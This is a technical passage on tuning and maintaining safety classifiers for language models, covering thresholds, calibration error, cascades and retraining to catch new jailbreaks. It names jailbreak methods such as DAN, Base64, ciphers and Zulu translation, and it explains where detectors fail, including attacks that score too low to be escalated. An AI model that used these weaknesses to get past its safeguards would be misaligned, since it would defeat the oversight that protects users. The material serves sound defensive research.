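After choosing a checkpoint, the developer still has to decide how high a prompt must score before the system blocks it. They make this choice on validation data too, and it can go wrong even when the checkpoint is the best one available. Suppose every harmless validation prompt scores below 0.3 and every harmful one above 0.6, so the developer sets the threshold at 0.45. New customers then send harmless prompts that score around 0.5. The classifier still ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one, but the system blocks all of these new harmless prompts. Moving the threshold to 0.55 would fix this without retraining.

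### Starting from a tolerable false-positive rate

The developer usually begins by deciding the maximum share of harmless prompts the classifier may flag. They pick the threshold with the highest recall on the validation set among those that stay within this limit there. They then freeze the threshold and measure recall and the false-positive rate on the test set.

In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) chose the checkpoint and the threshold separately for a detector that judges whole conversations rather than single prompts. They chose the checkpoint that best located the passages responsible for an unsafe outcome. For the threshold, they chose the value that gave the highest recall with at most 5% false positives on development data that included 106 harmless conversations. They froze this threshold, 0.6451, before testing.

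| Harmless test conversations | Number | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as those used to set the threshold | 105 | 8.6% |
| Another kind, generated turn by turn in reply to the model | 77 | 1.3% |
| Both kinds together | 182 | 5.5% |
| Written to sound dangerous without being so | 587 | 20.4% |

The overall rate of 5.5% averages two quite different rates, although it looks close to the target. Chance could explain the 8.6% (nine conversations). A 5% limit on 106 conversations allows five false positives, and a threshold that produces exactly five could easily have a true false-positive rate of 2 to 11%. With a 1% limit, the range is about 0.5 to 1.8% for 1,000 harmless prompts and 0.8 to 1.2% for 10,000. Chance cannot explain the 20.4%, because those conversations are harder than the ones used to set the threshold.

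Recall also changed, from 78.6% on the test set to 45.2%, 33.1% and 16.8% on three outside collections of harmful conversations. The outside conversations stopped before the model's last reply, so the detector had less information, which may account for part of the drop.

### Most flags can be false alarms

Whether a false-positive rate is tolerable depends on how rare harmful prompts are. If a share $\pi$ of the traffic is harmful, the recall is $r$ and the false-positive rate is $f$, then

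$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, recall is 95% and the false-positive rate is 1%. Of a million prompts, 1,000 are harmful and the classifier catches 950 of them. It also flags 9,990 harmless prompts, so only about 9% of the flagged prompts are harmful. With the same recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it flags 999 harmless prompts, and about 49% of the flagged prompts are harmful.

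On a balanced benchmark, where half the prompts are harmful, the same reduction in false positives raises F1 only from 0.969 to 0.974. A developer who sets the threshold by F1 can therefore end up with far too many false alarms, as in this invented example.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | F1, half the prompts harmful | Precision, one in 1,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 5% | 0.96 | 2% |
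| 0.5 | 95% | 1% | 0.97 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 0.1% | 0.89 | 44% |

F1 is highest at a threshold of 0.5. A developer with a limit of 0.1% would choose 0.9, and one who only needs to select prompts for a second classifier might choose 0.3.

The conversation detector has a precision of 93.5% on its test set, where half the conversations are harmful. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful and nothing else changed, its precision would be about 1.4%.

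Classifiers with the same accuracy can also differ widely in recall when the false-positive rate is strictly limited. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), an encoder with 395 million parameters matched the accuracy of a 1.24-billion-parameter guard model that generates reasoning before its verdict, but the encoder had much higher recall under a strict limit.

### When the probabilities themselves matter

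A threshold set from a false-positive rate depends only on the order of the scores. Some developers instead work out the threshold from the costs of the two errors. If a missed attack costs $c_m$ and a false alarm costs $c_f$, blocking a prompt with probability $p$ of being harmful is the cheaper choice when

$$p>\frac{c_f}{c_f+c_m}$$

If missing an attack is 60 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the system should block every prompt whose probability of being an attack is above 1/61, or about 1.6%. This threshold works only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often prompts are actually attacks. For example, about 2% of the prompts that score 0.02 should be attacks.

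The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts $N$ verdicts into $M$ bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence, the probability the classifier gives to the label it chose. In each bin, they compare the average confidence with the share of correct verdicts, and then average the differences:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

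For example, if 80 of 100 verdicts with an average confidence of 0.95 are correct, and 55 of another 100 with an average confidence of 0.60 are correct, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05. The two groups are the same size, so the ECE is the simple average of the gaps, 0.10 or 10%.

A useless classifier can have a low ECE. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a model that calls everything harmless with complete confidence has an ECE of 0.1%. The developer should therefore also calculate ECE for harmful prompts alone. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) cites such a case from Biswas's work on injection detectors, whose scores were poorly calibrated on attacks even before the attacks changed.

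The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which Berta and colleagues used in deciding when to stop. In a guard model, which computes a raw score (a logit) for each label, it means dividing the logits $z_h$ (harmful) and $z_s$ (safe) by a temperature $T$, the inverse of the earlier $\beta$:

$$p=\frac{e^{z_h/T}}{e^{z_h/T}+e^{z_s/T}}$$

With logits of 4 and 0, the probability of harm is 0.98 at $T=1$ and 0.88 at $T=2$. The probability stays above a threshold of 0.5 but drops below one of 0.9, so the developer has to set the threshold again after scaling.

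Correcting for a change in how common harmful prompts are requires adding the same constant to all the log-odds, which scaling alone cannot do. Suppose a classifier is well calibrated on a validation set that is half harmful and then screens traffic in which one prompt in 1,000 is harmful. If the mix of prompts within each class stays the same, the developer has to divide the odds of harm by 999. A score of 0.9 then corresponds to a probability of harm of about 0.9%, and a score of 0.999 to 50%.

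### How well guard models are calibrated

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang et al., 2024) measured the calibration of nine open guard models on 12 public datasets. It tested the six models that can classify user prompts on seven prompt datasets. Their average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4 to 28.5%, and values above 10% usually count as poor. WildGuard and the three versions of Llama Guard were overconfident, with most of their verdicts at 90 to 100% confidence, but NVIDIA's two Aegis guards were not.

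Calibration error differs greatly between datasets, which the averages don't show. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation set and 68.1% on HarmBench. Every HarmBench prompt counts as harmful, so an error that large mainly reflects prompts the model confidently labelled safe. Some of these misses may come from different definitions of harm, as HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text.

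The team also tried three corrections that need no retraining:

- For temperature scaling, they fitted $T$ on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes many harmless ones with alarming wording, and used it on every dataset.
- Contextual calibration requires no labelled data. It divides each label's probability by the probability that the guard gives that label when the input is a single space.
- Batch calibration divides by the average probabilities over a batch of unlabelled prompts instead.

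The table gives each guard's ECE (%), averaged over the seven ordinary datasets, and its ECE on a set of HarmBench jailbreak prompts.

| Guard model | Ordinary: uncorrected | Ordinary: temperature | Ordinary: contextual | Ordinary: batch | Jailbreaks: uncorrected | Jailbreaks: contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 | 69.3 | 58.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 24.1 | 59.6 | 35.0 |
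| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 | 46.2 | 36.3 |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 29.5 | 40.4 | 54.5 |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 28.7 | 54.4 | 52.5 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 | 34.9 | 26.2 |

On ordinary prompts, contextual calibration was best for four of the six guards, but it never lowered the average by more than about 3 points. On jailbreaks, it lowered the mean over the six guards from 50.8% to 43.9%, while temperature scaling lowered it only to 49.1% and batch calibration raised it to 54.2%.

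Contextual calibration amounts to moving the threshold, so its gains are less impressive than they look. Llama Guard 2 gives a blank input (a single space) a 98.9% probability of being safe. After the correction, it calls a prompt harmful whenever its original probability of harm is above 1.1%. This helps on datasets with many harmful prompts but hurts on realistic traffic. The guard's ECE fell from 30.3 to 14.8% on HarmBench but rose from 15.9 to 22.8% on ToxicChat, where most prompts are harmless. WildGuard's threshold drops to 0.5%. Its ECE fell to almost zero on the two datasets with only harmful prompts but doubled to 39.0% on ToxicChat, which suggests that it was flagging far too many prompts. Aegis Defensive gives a space only a 29.4% probability of being safe, so its threshold rises to about 71%. Its error fell on ToxicChat and rose on jailbreaks. A developer who has a few thousand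 harmless prompts should use them to set the threshold directly instead of deriving it from the guard's output on a blank input.

On jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%, which the team takes as a warning that accurate guards can still be unreliable. Overconfidence alone cannot explain so high an ECE, because it can add no more than the share of wrong verdicts, and an F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of verdicts were wrong. Either WildGuard was badly underconfident on many prompts it classified correctly, or the two figures were calculated from different labels. The high ECE is therefore not good evidence that jailbreaks made WildGuard overconfident.

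### How thresholds move with the data

In Fomin's tests on held-out datasets, the best threshold differed widely between some datasets. F1 was highest at a threshold of 0.01 for BIPIA and Deepset and at 0.73 for Jayavibhav. For all the held-out predictions together, the best threshold was 0.01, which gave an F1 of 0.848, compared with 0.793 at the default of 0.5. Compared with each dataset's best threshold, the default lowered F1 by 17 points on BIPIA and by less than one point on Jayavibhav.

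The mix of labels explains some of this variation. Since 95% of the BIPIA prompts are harmful, flagging every prompt gives an F1 of about 0.97, and a very low threshold comes close to that. But only 37% of the Deepset prompts are harmful, so the scores themselves must have been too low on that dataset.

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced the false-positive rate from 6.8% to 3.7% but lowered the share of jailbreaks caught from 71.2% to 59.5%. Fomin also set the probe's threshold to match the false-positive rates of two text classifiers from Meta.

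| Probe threshold | False-positive rate | Jailbreaks caught by the probe | Jailbreaks caught by Meta's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.8% | 71.2% | – |
| 0.9 | 3.7% | 59.5% | – |
| Set to match Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 55.6% | 28.9% |
| Set to match Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 20.4% | 48.5% |

At its default threshold, the probe catches 23 percentage points more jailbreaks than Prompt Guard 2, but it catches 28 points fewer when the two have the same false-positive rate. A developer with a strict limit on false alarms who compared them at their default settings would choose the wrong classifier.

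False-positive rates vary as much between harmless sources. At a threshold of 0.5, Fomin's probes flagged 0.4% of Dolly, a set of everyday instructions, and 17.4% of the Enron emails when each was held out. A developer who set the threshold on everyday instructions could block a large share of an email assistant's traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold keeping its intended false-positive rate on new harmless data.

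For classifiers that read images and text together, how well a threshold carries over to new data can vary widely. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), thresholds chosen for 5% false positives on training data gave about 6% on test data. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), thresholds with the same target gave false positive rates as high as 79% on new data. Resetting them on harmless examples from the new data brought the average back to about 5%. Probes on the Qwen model then had an average recall of 13.4%, close to the 13.7% maximum for any threshold at that false positive rate. Recall was low because these probes had largely lost the ability to rank harmful inputs above harmless ones, which changing the threshold cannot restore.

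A developer can reset the threshold without retraining, using only harmless prompts. Unlabelled traffic can replace these when the share of harmful prompts is far below the limit on the false positive rate. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the limit is 2%, the developer can set the threshold to flag 2% of all traffic, and the false positive rate will be very close to the limit. With a limit of 0.1%, people have to remove the harmful prompts first, because those alone could account for every flag.

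A product with several kinds of traffic can have a threshold for each. If the system cannot tell the kinds apart, the developer has to pick a single threshold that keeps false alarms acceptable for the harmless source with the most of them, and accept lower recall on the others.

### Confident errors in two-stage systems

A system with two thresholds, which sends only the prompts between them to a stronger model, relies on the small classifier for all the others. The error rate of the whole system is

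$$P(\text{error})=P(\text{small model confident and wrong})+P(\text{input sent on and large model wrong})$$

A better large model can catch more attacks only among the prompts that the small classifier sends to it. Suppose the small classifier scores 60 of 100 new attacks below 0.1, 30 between 0.1 and 0.9, and 10 above 0.9. If the system allows prompts below 0.1, blocks those above 0.9 and sends the rest to the large model, even a perfect large model raises recall to only 40%. In GuardChain, up to 60% of the attacks from new sources scored too low to reach the large model.

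Correcting the small classifier's confidence does not remove this limit. Temperature scaling keeps the order of the scores, so it has the same effect as moving the two thresholds. If the 60 missed attacks score about 0.01 and half of all harmless prompts score at least as high, the system cannot send those attacks on without also sending on half of its traffic. The design saves computing power when the small classifier's mistakes fall near the middle of its score range, as they often do on familiar prompts. On unfamiliar prompts, the classifier may detect no sign of harm and give a score close to zero.

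The developer can set the lower threshold by the same procedure as a blocking threshold, but the limit is the share of traffic the stronger model can handle, say 10%. They choose the lower threshold that gives the highest recall on held-out sources within that share. A band placed symmetrically around 0.5 leaves some of this capacity unused if few prompts score near the middle. The system can also send the stronger model prompts that look unlike the training data, whatever their score.

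*When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) proves that a cascade makes more errors than its strongest model alone, even without an attacker, if the strongest model is at least as accurate as the earlier ones on the inputs they settle and more accurate on some of them. This condition may not hold for input classifiers. In the DeepMind experiment that sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than Flash alone, so the probe was probably more accurate than Flash on many of the prompts it settled. The developer should also compare the models on unfamiliar prompts, by running both on everything in a held-out source and counting the attacks that the small model confidently passes and the large one catches.

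## Checking and retraining after deployment

Users and attackers change what they send once a classifier is in use, so the recall and false-positive rate measured before release gradually go out of date. To keep them current, the developer can repeat these steps every week or month:

1. Sample recent traffic, including prompts that the classifier let through.
2. Have people label the sample.
3. Estimate recall and the false-positive rate, with their margins of error.
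4. Leave the classifier alone, move the threshold or retrain.
5. Validate any changed version before releasing it.

In step 4, the developer should usually leave the classifier alone if neither rate has changed by more than its margin of error. If either has, moving the threshold is enough as long as the new attacks still score above nearly all harmless prompts. Otherwise the developer has to retrain.

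Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a cycle of checking and retraining at the security company Sangfor. Staff used to find each new attack, label data and retrain by hand, which took a few days to a couple of weeks. Now they only confirm that a threat is new, and language models write and check about 4,000 training examples for it. The system then retrains a 1.7-billion-parameter guard model. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without further help.

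### Estimating recall when misses leave no record

Reading the flagged prompts is enough to monitor the false-positive rate but not recall, because a missed harmful prompt looks like any other prompt in the logs. Suppose a product receives a million prompts a week, of which 1,000 are harmful. The classifier catches 800 of them and flags 999 harmless prompts. It lets through the other 998,201 prompts, of which 200, or about one in 5,000, are harmful.

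If people label a random 5,000 of the week's unflagged prompts, they will find one miss on average, with a 37% chance of finding none. One miss in the sample is compatible with anything from 5 to 1,112 misses in the week's traffic, so recall could be between 42% and 99%.

Sampling by score makes better use of the labels. Say 10,000 of the prompts that got through score above 0.1, and these include 150 of the 200 misses. If people label 2,500 of them and 2,500 of the rest, they will find about 37 misses in the higher-scoring group, compared with fewer than one from that group in the random sample. To correct for the uneven sampling, the developer gives each labelled prompt a weight $w_i$, equal to one divided by its chance of selection:

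$$\hat r=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i\,\text{flag}(x_i)}{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is the prompt's label, as before. Each prompt from the higher-scoring group represents four prompts, and each from the lower-scoring group represents 395.

This gives a good estimate of the misses near the threshold, about 150 plus or minus 41, but a poor estimate of the confident misses. The 2,500 low-scoring prompts in the sample will most likely contain no misses. The developer would then estimate recall at 84% when it is actually 80%, and could not rule out as many as 1,186 misses among all low-scoring prompts. The developer should therefore report the two groups separately.

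*Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai et al., 2021) refined this method for image classifiers that detect rare categories. The best sampling rate for estimating recall is proportional to the square root of the probability that an item is positive. A passed prompt with a 1% probability of being harmful should therefore be ten times as likely to enter the sample as one with a probability of 0.01%. Because this requires calibrated probabilities, the refined method alternates between labelling a batch and recalibrating the scores. It needed up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods. With 100 labels, the variance of its F1 estimate was as low as 0.005, which is still a standard error of about 0.07.

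For rare categories, Poms and colleagues sample only from the highest-scoring items and accept that this can undercount misses. This approach is poorly suited to an input classifier, because its most dangerous misses may score close to zero. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) develops a related method for data with a million or more ordinary items for each rare one.

### Other ways to find misses

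A second classifier can help identify prompts worth labelling. *Lattice* (2026) describes a system that runs a general-purpose guardrail alongside the deployed ones and examines the conversations on which they disagree. Ming and colleagues point out that this method can't detect an attack that they all miss. User reports help too, but *LiSA* (2026), a paper on adapting guardrails without retraining, assumes that they arrive only occasionally. They probably also reveal more false alarms than misses, since someone whose harmful request succeeded has little reason to report it.

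A missed jailbreak can also leave evidence in the main model's reply. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that starts from harmful replies. A language model separates the jailbreak template from the request inside it. The monitor then puts ten other harmful requests into the template and counts how many kinds of harm appear in the replies. Five or more kinds indicate a general-purpose jailbreak.

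On ordinary jailbreaks, the monitor was worse than a text classifier. It found 95.9% of those that had produced a harmful reply, with a false-positive rate of 1%. But on two automated attacks absent from the classifier's training data, the monitor found 51% and 79% of the successful prompts, while the classifier found 10% and 14%. The monitor acts too late to stop the first harmful reply, but it can find examples for the next round of training.

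### Testing detectors in date order

In a date-ordered test, the developer trains on everything up to a certain day, tests on the following period, adds that period to the training data and repeats.

Piet and colleagues built a test from 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated February to December 2023. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on the first month of data. Without retraining, the model went from missing 0.2% of jailbreaks to missing 5.5% over the next nine months.

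The team then retrained the detector weekly in two ways. One used the correct labels for all new prompts. The other, called self-training, used no new human labels. Instead, the previous week's detector labelled the new prompts, and the team trained a new detector on all the data so far. The table gives recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

| Initial labelled data and training method | False-positive rate | No retraining | Weekly, own labels | Weekly, correct labels |
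|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month, whole model | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One week, whole model | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week, whole model | 1% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One month, output layer only | 1% | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |
| One month, whole model, retrained on the most uncertain half of the data | 1% | 98.0% | 97.8% | – |

With a month of labelled data, self-training worked as well as retraining on correct labels. In three of the other variations, it did slightly worse than no retraining, though the team ran each of these only once. A detector that trains on its own verdicts also learns its mistakes, so it needs to classify most new prompts correctly before it trains on them. The result for the output layer is a warning for developers of probes, because probes also leave the language model unchanged.

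The jailbreaks in this test probably changed more gradually than those a product would face. About 3,000 of the 3,900 come from only 74 templates, which the team sampled according to their popularity on a website and combined with different harmful requests. A template could therefore recur for months, giving the detector many chances to learn it. Nearly all the harmless prompts come from another source, WildChat, so the detector could also have relied partly on differences in style. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt to the detector. An attacker who adapted could send slightly altered versions of an attack that already gets through, and the detector would label them harmless during self-training.

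### Learning from unfamiliar prompts

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, use unfamiliarity to decide when to update. Their classifier is a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, very small by current standards, which they trained on short Aegis prompts. For each new prompt, the system averages the activations of one of the model's last layers into a vector $f(x)$ and measures its distance from the average safe and the average unsafe training prompt:

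$$d_c(x)=\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average vector for class $c$. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the training vectors vary, so a deviation counts more in a direction where they vary little. The system treats a prompt as unfamiliar if both distances are larger than those of 99% of the training prompts.

The team made 1,050 jailbreaks by applying ten attacks to unsafe prompts. Three were role-play or instruction templates (AIM, DAN and a combination of known tricks), and two hid the request in nested fiction or a fictional program (DeepInception and SmartGPT). The rest used code (Code Chameleon), Base64, a Caesar cipher, an invented cipher or translation into Zulu. The system flagged about 95% of the jailbreaks as unfamiliar. The reported precision implies that it also flagged about 33 of 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. At that rate, it would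 flag about 35,000 of every million ordinary prompts in live traffic.

For each attack, the team then trained the classifier on about 50 of the unfamiliar prompts, one at a time, and tested it on 50 others. The classifier reached its best recall after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard. The team also trained one model on all ten attacks in sequence. It caught all the test prompts after training on every available prompt, but only 86% of the Base64 prompts and 92% of the Zulu ones when training on each attack stopped at 95% recall. Yang and colleagues do not explain how recall could end below the stopping target. The stopping rule may have used different prompts from the final test, or later updates may have undone some of the improvement.

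Every unfamiliar prompt in these tests was harmful, so a classifier that learned to block everything unfamiliar would have done just as well. A classifier trained on harmful prompts in Zulu might also block ordinary questions in Zulu, which the study doesn't include. A developer who uses this method should have people label the unfamiliar prompts and should add harmless ones in the same language or format to the training and validation sets.

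Ming and colleagues at Sangfor generate harmless prompts to pair with the harmful ones for each new threat. For gambling, the harmful prompts ask for help with gambling and the harmless ones ask how to avoid its risks, so topic alone does not determine the label. The researchers also point out that novelty detectors miss new kinds of harm expressed in ordinary language if they rely on how a prompt looks.

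### Repair with an acceptance standard

An alarm prompts the developer to investigate, but they also need a rule for accepting the repaired version. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) tested a full cycle with such a rule in *Regime-Conditional Verification*. Their classifiers judge a prompt together with its reply, so the results apply only indirectly to input classifiers.

One method is to leave the classifier unchanged and train two probes on its activations. The first probe estimates the probability that a "safe" verdict is wrong, and the second estimates the probability that an "unsafe" verdict is wrong. The system reverses verdicts that are probably wrong and raises an alarm if doubtful verdicts become more common, which requires no new labels.

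For the main test, they used Llama Guard 3 8B and added one new category of harm at a time to recorded prompts and replies. Its share rose gradually from zero to 30%. With ten categories and ten random seeds, there were 100 episodes. After an alarm, the repair went as follows:

1. Label 300 items and use them to retrain and recalibrate the probes.
2. Test the new probes on a separate block of 300 labelled items.
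3. Accept them if recall is at most 5 points below its level before the change and the false-positive rate is at most 5 points above.
4. Otherwise label 300 more items and try again, up to four attempts in total.

This repaired 79 of the 100 episodes, 64 of them at the first attempt, with a median of 600 labels per episode, including the test block. When Sandoval and Topcu used all the available data instead of limiting the labels, 87 episodes passed. In a separate test, the alarm sounded in all 100 runs, and the new category made up a median of 11.5% of the traffic when it did. The alarm also sounded in 14 of 90 runs in which nothing had changed.

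Probes counted as "repaired" here if they met the standard, whether or not they had improved. Recall rose in only 44 of the 79 cases, stayed the same in 27 and fell in eight. The median change was 1.4 points. The limit on false positives is also very loose for most products. In one episode that the paper details, the false positive rate could rise from 1.9% to 6.9% and still be within the limit.

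The test block is small for a tolerance of 5 points, and one block contained only 47 harmful items. If recall before the change was 81%, the new probes have to catch at least 36 of the 47. Probes with a true recall of 81% would fail this test about 17% of the time, and probes with a true recall of 71% would pass about 25% of the time. Because all four attempts use the same block, weak probes also get more than one chance to pass. Sandoval and Topcu found one mistaken failure. Repaired probes that had failed on this block with a recall of 74.5% passed on a set of 573 harmful items with a recall of 78.4%.

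In tests with several changes in a row, the result of each accepted repair became the standard for the next. Recall could therefore fall from 81% to 76%, then 71%, then 66% over three repairs without breaking the rule. Judging every repair against the original standard would prevent this. A language model produced the labels and the changes in traffic were simulated, so the tests do not show how often repairs would succeed in a real product.

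### What retraining does to the validation data

Suppose the developer finds 100 attacks that the classifier misses, adds them to the training data and retrains it, and the new version catches 99. This shows that the classifier learned those prompts. To find out whether it would catch the next variant, the developer needs to test it on attacks that are not in the training data and have no near duplicates there. Even those attacks stop being independent evidence once the developer uses them to choose a checkpoint.

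Reusing one validation set across updates makes this worse, because each result influences what the developer tries next. The earlier formula for $\varepsilon$, the margin of error that holds for all $K$ versions at once on $n$ prompts, shows by how much.

Suppose the developer tests one new version a month for a year on the same $n=2{,}000$ prompts. If they fix all 12 versions in advance, $K$ is 12 and $\varepsilon$ is 3.9 points. If each version depends on the earlier results, $K$ has to include every version they might have tested. If they see only a pass or fail each month, there are up to $1+2+4+\dots+2^{11}=4{,}095$ possible versions, and $\varepsilon$ is 5.5 points. If they see the exact number of errors, each test has 2,001 possible results and $\varepsilon$ rises to 14.8 points. These are worst-case limits, and the actual error is usually much smaller. The limits do not apply if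 the developer reads the misclassified validation prompts and writes similar ones for training, which can make the validation score almost meaningless.

One remedy is to rotate the data by date. In June, the developer could train on prompts from before April, validate on those from April and test the chosen version on those from May. In July, the April prompts join the training set, the May prompts become the validation set and the June prompts become the test set. Variants of an old attack often reappear, so the developer should also remove near duplicates across the months.

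A developer who cannot label enough new data each month can limit how often they use the test set, for example by testing only one version per update, and look only at whether that version passes. After a fixed number of uses, the developer moves the set to validation and replaces it with a new test set.

Prompts that the classifier once got wrong belong in a regression test, a fixed collection that every new version has to classify correctly. It should include harmless prompts that earlier versions blocked as well as attacks they missed. Since the developer trains on many of these prompts, passing the test shows only that earlier repairs still work.

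### Stopping an update before it causes forgetting

An update can teach the classifier to detect a new attack but make it forget an older one, as happened with Mamba's toxicity detection. The developer therefore needs both old and new prompts, with harmful and harmless examples of each, to decide when to stop training. The table gives invented results for one update.

| | Before the update | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
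|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, new attack | 20% | 70% | 88% | 93% | **95%** |
| Recall, older attacks | **91%** | **91%** | 90% | 86% | 81% |
| False positives, ordinary prompts | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| False positives, harmless prompts in the new style | 1% | 2% | 3% | 9% | 20% |

Early stopping based only on the new attack would select step 400, where the classifier misses more than twice as many older attacks as before and blocks a fifth of the harmless prompts in the new style. A developer who looked only at the older attacks would keep the original version, since no step improves on it. A better rule is to set limits on lost recall and false positives first, then keep the checkpoint within those limits that has the highest recall on the new attack. If the limits are, for example, a loss of 1 point of recall on older attacks and false-positive rates of 0.1% and 5%,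 this rule selects step 200.

A limit of 1 point on the drop in recall requires a large validation set. If, out of 2,000 older attacks, an updated classifier misses 30 that it used to catch and catches 10 that it used to miss, recall falls by 1 point, plus or minus 0.6. The developer should look at the losses and gains as well as the difference. When Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 in one episode and checked 1,290 older items, four to eight correct verdicts became wrong and three to eight wrong ones became correct, depending on the random seed. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but a newly missed attack could still matter.

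The update method also affects forgetting. Yang and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. After learning the new attacks, the fully fine-tuned model had a median F1 of 0.80 on ordinary Aegis prompts, and the LoRA version had 0.85. Both had a median recall of 100% on the attacks. But 640 of the 954 ordinary prompts are unsafe, so a model that flagged everything would also catch every attack and have an F1 of 0.80 for the unsafe class. Full fine-tuning may have made the model flag almost everything. Separate results for safe and unsafe prompts would show whether it did.

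If no checkpoint stays within the limits, the developer can mix older prompts into the update's training data and try again. They can also train a new classifier on all the data collected so far, as Piet and colleagues did each week, but each run takes more compute as the data accumulate.
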